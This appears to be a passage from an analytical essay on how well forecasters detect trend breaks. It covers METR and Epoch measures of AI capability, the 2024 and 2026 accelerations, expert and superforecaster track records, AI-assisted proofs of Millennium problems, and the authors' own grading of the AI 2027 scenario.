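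These scores leave out technologies nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation, since a country can lose a war to a weapon it didn't foresee. Asimov's 1964 predictions left out the internet, as Scientific American notes. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has tried to be more careful than most, publishing dated predictions in January 2018 and reviewing them every year. His 2026 review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), drops the long tables, partly because few of the dates are left and partly because many things have gone in directions nobody expected.

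## The breaks in AI trends in 2024 and 2026, and how long they took to confirm

Recent progress in AI is easier to check than most futurists' predictions because two research groups measure it. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, estimates how long a task each model can complete. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, combines results from dozens of benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. Both measures began to rise faster in 2024. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored well above even the faster trend. Researchers took months to confirm the 2024 change, and they still disagree about the 2026 one.

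### Two yardsticks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it measures a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate:

1. Skilled professionals do most of the tasks while METR times them.
2. The AI model tries each task six times, and METR scores the results.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

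A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. The success rate is an average across tasks. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than most real work.

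METR's time horizon estimates become unreliable when models can do nearly every task in the test. In January 2026 the test had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the times for the rest. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from under 3 hours to over 12. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

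The Epoch Capabilities Index has to compare models that took different tests, so it estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. Epoch gives the formula for a related index of maths problems. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a problem of difficulty b is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a measures how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one unit more of ability raises it to 73%. Epoch scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

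This index is also less reliable when the tests are too easy. Under its formula, raising a score from 95% to 97% takes as much extra ability as raising it from 50% to 63%, but a few faulty questions could hide the smaller gain.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to all such measures because, unlike a thermometer, they don't have equal units. For example, a time horizon that doubles every seven months curves upward when plotted in hours but forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A trend break on one index could therefore be an artifact of that index, so it is more convincing when several different measures show it.

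### How Epoch found the break of 2024

Epoch AI tested for a break using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Only 17 of them set a record when they came out, and the test uses those. It compares a single straight line with two lines that meet at a date T:

score = A + B × t + C × max(0, t − T)

The last term is zero before T, so the score rises by B points a year until T and by B + C points a year after it. Epoch tried 5,000 dates for T and kept 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared errors. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, which is 1.85 times as steep.

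Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test has to charge for the extra flexibility. One common way is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), for which lower is better:

AIC = n × ln(S/n) + 2k

Here n is the number of records, S is the sum of the squared errors and k is the number of quantities estimated, which is two for a single line and four for a line with a break. The single line scored 48.8 and the line with a break scored 43.6, where lower is better. Adding the break reduced the typical error from about 3.7 index points to 2.9. The gap of 5.2 favours the break by e^(5.2/2), or 13.5 to 1. With a stricter penalty for complexity, the ratio fell to 5.7 to 1. When Epoch resampled the records 2,000 times, the line with a break scored better in 90% of the samples on the first criterion and about 80% on the stricter one.

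This is good evidence that something changed, but it gives only a rough idea of how much or when. The 90% range is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. The date range ends before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024. Such models work through a problem at length before answering, and Epoch thinks they explain the acceleration. The early date may come from the method, which forces the two trend lines to meet. If scores jumped in September and then grew faster, the best meeting point would fall some months earlier.

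### METR's revised doubling times

METR's first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), introduced the 50% time horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR changed the set of tasks and re-estimated the trend.

| Models included | Doubling time with the old tasks | Doubling time with the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
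| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The average for the whole period stayed at seven months, although the recent figures showed much faster growth. For models from before 2023, METR reused its old estimates in both columns. A forecaster who checked only the long-run average would have seen no break.

Some of the apparent speed-up came from the new tasks rather than new models. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. Economists have the same problem when revised GDP figures move the start of a recession. The 4.3-month doubling time since 2023 has a confidence interval of about 3.5 to 5.3 months.

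### Why one measure out of four showed no break

A better test is how well each curve predicts models that were not used to fit it. Epoch AI ran this test on eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It fitted each curve to early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

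Separate lines for reasoning models and other models best described the Epoch index, METR's time horizon and a combined maths index. A single straight line did worse on all three. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast, which makes this both a jump and a trend break, like the superconductors of 1986–87. But several smooth, upward-bending curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so the test couldn't determine the exact growth rate.

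On the fourth measure, a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch suggests that the test's design may explain this. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, conditions that AI companies have not focused on in training. The other explanation is that the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so even a real break would be hard to detect.

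The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and maths tasks, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train models by automatically rewarding correct ones. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

### When the break became visible

Epoch's published scores can be used to reconstruct roughly what the same test would have shown earlier. Each row of the table leaves out all later models and fixes the break at April 2024. The last column gives the AIC odds in favour of a break, where 1 means that the test favours neither result.

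| Newest model included | Record-setting models | Odds in favour of a break |
|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | 12 | 0.6 |
| o3, April 2025 | 13 | about 2 |
| o3-pro, June 2025 | 14 | about 6 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 15 | about 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 17 | 13.5 (Epoch's figure) |

At the end of 2024, a single line still described the data better than a line with a break, even though o1 was already far above the old trend. The evidence for a break became fairly strong between June and August 2025, 14 to 16 months after the estimated break and 9 to 11 months after the first reasoning model. A forecaster at the time would probably have needed longer, because this reconstruction was made knowing where to look for the break and uses scores that Epoch calculated later from more complete data.

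The break took time to confirm because, like all trend breaks, it was at first hard to distinguish from ordinary error around the trend line. A rise from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year adds only 3.6 points in the first six months, about the size of the typical error.

METR's doubling times show how much the time horizon can rise during such a delay. If it goes from doubling every seven months to doubling every 4.3 months and nobody notices for nine months, it will have doubled about 2.1 times by then, a 4.3-fold rise (2^(9/4.3)).

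| Detection lag | Rise expected at the old pace | Actual rise | Actual horizon relative to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.2 times |
| 9 months | 2.4-fold | 4.3-fold | 1.7 times |
| 16 months | 4.9-fold | 13-fold | 2.7 times |

The fourth column better measures the harm to someone who was already planning for the old trend. After nine months, that person would expect models to handle eight-hour tasks when they could handle 14-hour tasks. Someone who had assumed no progress would be wrong by a factor of four.

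### The Mythos jump

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. The company keeps its own version of the Epoch index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Its models' scores on this index had risen steadily by about 15 points a year, until Mythos Preview scored well above the trend. The notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* list the slopes that Anthropic reported when it split the trend at three different models.

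| Line split at | Slope before, points a year | Slope after, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The highest ratio deserves little weight, because the later line covers only two months and depends almost entirely on one model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post whose writer admits not anticipating the jump, estimates the gain from Anthropic's graph at about 8 points. Over two months, that is a rate of 48 points a year, but the rate would have been 32 if Anthropic had announced the same model a month later.

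AI Impacts' method, which subtracts the time that has passed, puts Mythos Preview about four months ahead of trend on a gain of 8 points. With the steeper slope of 67.4, the lead is nearly seven months. Both figures are far below the project's ten-year minimum, but that minimum suits slower fields. For AI, it is more useful to ask whether the faster pace lasted.

Anthropic may simply have trained a much larger model. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests that it is about five times as large. In that case the company had brought forward some progress, and the next models should have fallen back towards the old trend line. But an outside guess of its training compute, about 10²⁷ calculations, is close to the industry's long-run trend, so the training run may have been large only by Anthropic's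 standards.

Todd also thought the result could be a fluke, or that Anthropic could be catching up with its rivals. When outsiders converted Mythos Preview's score to Epoch's public index, which includes models from all the companies, it came out roughly on trend. The conversion started from Anthropic's own scores, though, so it wasn't an independent measurement.

The third possibility was a lasting acceleration, either because models were learning general skills that carry over to longer tasks or because AI was speeding up the research itself. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic said it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified to human research. Its staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company calculated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, since experiments also need computing power.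 Todd reports a lower estimate of 1.6 times, which would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. But the AI help that mattered for building Mythos Preview came from earlier, weaker models.

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and was back on the old trend line. This is only weak evidence that the jump was a one-off, because a smaller model released so soon afterwards could not have benefited much from Mythos Preview.

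METR's time horizon couldn't settle the matter either. The two blog posts extrapolated 50% horizons of about 40 and 87 hours for Mythos Preview, both longer than the longest task in METR's set, which takes about 30 hours.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic, no speed-up at Google

The best evidence so far that the pace really changed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data, including scores for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's version of the index to compare progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

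| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone fit a single step at Mythos with no other change of pace, but argues that this explanation no longer works once the unreleased internal models are added. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) A jump and a smaller break can also occur together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a step at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also matched the data well.

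METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

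Another possible explanation is that both breaks had the same cause. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 break was OpenAI's, since Anthropic's models show no speed-up that year. Anthropic's break came in late 2025 and was about the same size. Each company's slope roughly doubled once, so Anthropic may just have been late to benefit from the same training methods. Progress at the industry's leading edge has not doubled in speed twice, which fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. To explain that figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

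If Anthropic was catching up, its slope should stay near the new rate or fall back to the industry's, but if AI is doing more and more of the research, the slope should keep getting steeper. The year or so of data on the new pace is too little to tell which explanation is right. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

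By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant overall acceleration of AI research at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. According to the report, AI has automated some parts of that research, but people remain involved.

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements can both be true if AI's help has so far only made up for research problems getting harder. An interview is weaker evidence than a formal assessment, but an assessment could miss a recent change.

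Anthropic's safety policy depends on detecting such a change quickly. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy's threshold is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In August the company said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied 1.97. With an uncertainty as wide as 1.5 to 2.8, no measurement could have shown whether the true figure was above or below 2.

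METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the policy's early-warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR published that judgment on 5 November, 113 days later. At a doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon would have grown by about 80% in the meantime. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

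## AI forecasts checked against results, 2021 to 2026

Researchers took months to confirm that AI progress had sped up in 2024. It is easier to check whether anyone expected this, because several groups have published AI forecasts since 2021 with numbers and dates that outsiders can now compare with results. The forecasters range from winners of forecasting tournaments with no special knowledge of AI to AI specialists.

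### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts. They made forecasts, tried to persuade each other, and then revised their numbers.

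By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
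| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so they were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

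Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public, but individual participants did not beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the current trend continues". These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecast. There is weak evidence that the median beat "no change", but it didn't beat extrapolating the trend.

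The institute also hoped to learn whose views on long-term dangers deserved more trust, but it found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and participants' estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100.

### Odds on the Olympiad

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about AI's prospects at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, thought sudden jumps more likely. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance that an AI would win gold by 2025 at under 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as over 16%.

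| Forecast | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Experts, 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Christiano, 2021 | 8% | 0.85 |
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | 16% | 0.71 |
| An even chance | 50% | 0.25 |

All four forecasters thought gold was unlikely, so Yudkowsky's victory is modest. Christiano had worked out in advance how much it should count. Yudkowsky gave gold a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favor, a gain of only about 10%. Christiano also said it would be reasonable to update less, because neither of them had thought very carefully about the question.

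Christiano wrote that there was almost no trend to extrapolate, since few people had worked on getting computers to prove theorems. He therefore didn't consider the bet a good test of whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. A play-money market on the same question did better than any of the forecasters in the table. One trader described betting the market down from 58% to 40%, which seemed "a steal on the merits".

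By July 2024 an AI had reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which gave forecasters a year's warning that gold might be close. Paul Christiano had guessed there was about a 20% chance of bronze or silver by 2025.

### One year ahead: the 2025 survey

Forecasts made only a year ahead have been better. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict where AI would stand at the end of the year, and 421 took part. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. The last column below divides the actual gain by the gain in the median forecast, so 100% means the forecast was exactly right. The starting scores include results for OpenAI's o3 model, which came out while the survey was open.

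| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain as a share of forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
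| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 227% |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

On the four tests scored in percentages, the median forecast was off by an average of 10 percentage points, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 30. Forecasting no change was hard to beat in the 2022 tournament, but it works poorly for AI benchmarks.

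Forecasters' worst misses on benchmarks were for Cybench, which tests hacking, and SWE-bench Verified. Their Cybench forecasts were too low because some expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny, and others thought the benchmark looked hard and didn't check its trend. Their SWE-bench Verified forecasts were too high, though they correctly noted that companies were training hard for it and that scores tend to rise quickly in the middle of the scale. Epoch AI was puzzled that the score didn't get closer to 90%, and thought chance might be part of the reason.

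The revenue forecast was slightly more than half the true figure, partly because the survey gave participants an old starting number. The three companies' revenue was already about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Many participants also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew 4.8-fold. Even from the right starting point, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

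This is surprising because the participants expected more from AI than almost anyone. Half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They also greatly overestimated how much the public would worry about AI, so some of their forecasts about society were too high and others too low.

Participants also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during 2025. They gave 60% for hacking, 65% for AI acting on its own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many had thought AI would not be much help to people without expertise who wanted to make such weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings and dropped a fourth category, persuasion. The Brier score over the three forecasts is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time.

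People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later, so, as in the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy didn't show who was right about the long term. Some staff of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects human-level AI soon, did well. According to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the three who agreed to be named came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, though they expected too much progress on some tests.

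In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) explains that he had found the arguments for much faster AI progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. He had thought the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, might reach eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of a little over two hours. Progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but the large jump he had thought possible did not happen.

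### Forecasts for 2026 that lasted weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists every month, alongside superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts and the first three rounds of questions.

In the fourth round of the survey, in November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems, LiveCodeBench Pro, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while each of the previous best models had solved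 one. The forecast was still badly wrong, but its 2026 figure was about three problems below the result.

The eighth survey round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked how long the best 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year, from a baseline of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts as 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. About 85% of the rise that experts expected by December had therefore occurred before the survey closed.

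Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview almost two weeks before the survey opened, so the experts lacked only its time horizon. Their median was also close to what the old trend would have given. METR's long-run data showed the 50% horizon doubling every seven months. At that rate, the 80% horizon would have grown from 1.5 hours to about 3.4 hours by the end of the year. If it had doubled every 4.3 months, the rate METR measured for models since 2023, it would have reached about 5.8 hours. The panel may have discounted this faster trend, which was already in METR's published data.

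Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, did allow for it but was also too cautious. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured 50% time horizon was about five hours, she forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. Her new guess was over 100 hours.

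Extrapolation supports a large revision. If the horizon doubled every 131 days, it would grow from 12 hours in February to about 70 hours by the end of December. If it doubled every 89 days, METR's estimate for models since 2024, it would reach about 155 hours. But the February figure was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra put more weight on the model having solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least once.

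It may never be possible to score Cotra's revised forecast. METR's current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons that long, and in February she doubted that her colleagues there could create enough harder tasks to keep up. She also thought the idea of a time horizon might stop making sense for very long tasks, because people usually divide such work into parts.

### The Millennium problems

The panel was about right on whether AI would solve a famous mathematics problem, but badly wrong on when. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve another by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and a quarter gave less than 30%.

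A 60% chance over fifteen years is about 6% a year if the yearly chance is constant. Even an 81% chance would be only about 10% a year.

OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that it had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems. According to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, sometimes break down. Scientific American reported a mathematician's allegation that OpenAI had started on the problem after learning of his related work, which OpenAI denied. The panel's question also counts substantial help from AI, so the dispute hardly affects the result.

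Ten weeks later, AI had helped solve a second one, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

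Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, had expected the proof much later.

| When | Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | December 2059 |
| July 2026 | the 2040s |
| A week before the proof | 2035 |
| 20 November 2026 | proved |

The first figure came from only 21 Metaculus users. The later ones are from Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which warns that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date. A well-informed forecaster would probably have named a date somewhat before 2035, but nowhere near 2026. Claude did no better, answering 0.05% when somebody asked it for the chance of a proof within 40 days.

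On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, each solving an important open problem. One proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Despite this strong warning, Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, calls the later proof of the full hypothesis a huge surprise.

Within about a week, a betting market went from a 5% chance to over 50% that somebody would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028. Mowshowitz thinks that was an overreaction, though he also thinks 5% was too low.

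### AI 2027, graded by its authors

Most AI forecasters answer separate questions, but *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and soon becomes far more capable than people. Its pace can therefore be compared with that of real events. If something that takes twelve months in the scenario takes eighteen in reality, reality is moving at 67% of the scenario's pace.

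The *AI 2027* authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander described the scenario as perhaps 80th percentile for speed. The authors should therefore have expected progress at somewhat below 100% of the scenario's pace.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress in 2025 at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted, with a range of 58% to 66% depending on the averaging method.

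| Prediction | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18bn | about $20bn |
| Leading company worth $500bn | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Gap between the top American companies | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% depends on some debatable choices. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so the authors averaged by category to stop these from dominating. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Progress on the time horizon was 104% of the predicted pace when measured against one version of the authors' model, but 66% when measured against the graph they published, which contained an error. Depending on such choices, the scenario can look almost on schedule or well behind.

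The blog Second Thoughts objected that the figure mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres rather than what AI could do in the real world. AI's speed-up of AI research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that the companies' revenue had since overtaken its forecast. The authors had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, so part of the shortfall comes from a starting point that was too high.

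The forecasters judged that most of their verbal predictions for 2025 had held up, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. They were grading their own work, though, and some of these predictions were easy. By August 2026, after removing some old predictions, they estimated that progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario was wrong about how much the public would care about AI, and about China, whose government had not merged its AI projects by mid-2026 as far as the forecasters knew.

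### How the authors' dates moved

The AI Futures Project's forecasters lengthened their timelines during 2025 and shortened them in 2026. The table gives their median dates for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The figures come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

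| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| About January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April they cited faster growth in time horizons and how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was. In August they tried three methods, based on time horizons, how much AI speeds up programming, and revenue. All three gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he chose the settings for all three methods. They also acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

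Their next update, on 10 November, was much larger. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% under their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's.

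All of them now expect AI that can replace even the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. In August, Kokotajlo gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their model may have been wrong, or METR's estimate, which is uncertain and covers only one company, may be too high. But some of the simple extrapolations in the update give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028 even without assuming that AI will speed up research any further.

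The expert panel expects much slower progress. In spring 2026, its median expert gave an 80% chance that AI able to outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work would exist before 2100, and expected it in 2050 if it did. The two groups define their milestones differently, but not enough to explain a gap of more than twenty years, so at least one group's forecast will be badly wrong.

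### What the record supports

Forecasters have been fairly good at predicting AI benchmark results a year ahead while trends held steady. They did badly when a trend broke, and on real-world effects such as revenue and public opinion, even over a single year. Most of the large errors on AI capabilities were underestimates, but forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and the speed-up of AI research in 2025 were clearly too high.

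This record contains far fewer independent tests than forecasts. The four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. The 2025 survey and the AI 2027 grading cover the same year, share some questions and include some of the same people. Cotra's forecast and the panel's both soon looked too low because of the same two Anthropic models, released about two months apart. The two Millennium proofs came within eleven weeks of each other. That leaves perhaps four separate tests: language models up to 2025, the year 2025, the models of early 2026, and mathematics in autumn 2026. These are not fully independent either, because the same training methods contributed to several of them.

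Early scoring also favours people who expected fast progress. If a forecast gave an event a 60% chance of happening by 2040 and it has already happened by 2026, the forecast can look too slow. But nobody can show that the forecast was too fast until the deadline is much closer. As a result, most of the long-range AI forecasts settled so far were too slow.

The next large batch of results from the 2022 tournament is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

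## What the cases share and where they differ

AI forecasters, economists and models that extrapolate technology costs all predict fairly well until a trend breaks. The table compares the cases.

| Case | Events studied | Base rate | Typical warning | Whether? | When? | How large? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes after share-price run-ups | 21 crashes after 40 American run-ups | 14% in any two years, 53% after a run-up | About 6 months from signal to peak | About an even chance | No | Roughly |
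| Recessions | 153 in 63 countries | 12% of country-years | 6 to 24 months from the American yield curve, almost none from economists | Fairly well from the yield curve | No | No |
| Banking crises | 50 in 42 countries | 4% of country-years | Up to 3 years | Partly, from debt and asset prices together | No | Hardly tested |
| Large technology jumps | 10 events in 38 trends | 0.1% per trend per year | 1 to 12 years in four well-documented cases | For known thresholds, but not for discoveries | Roughly, for thresholds | Often, for thresholds |
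| Breaks in cost trends | Not counted, among 53 technologies | Unknown, apparently low | None from the model | No | No | No |
| Breaks in AI trends | 2, one of them disputed | Unknown | None, and 9 to 16 months to confirm the first | No | No | Roughly, afterwards |

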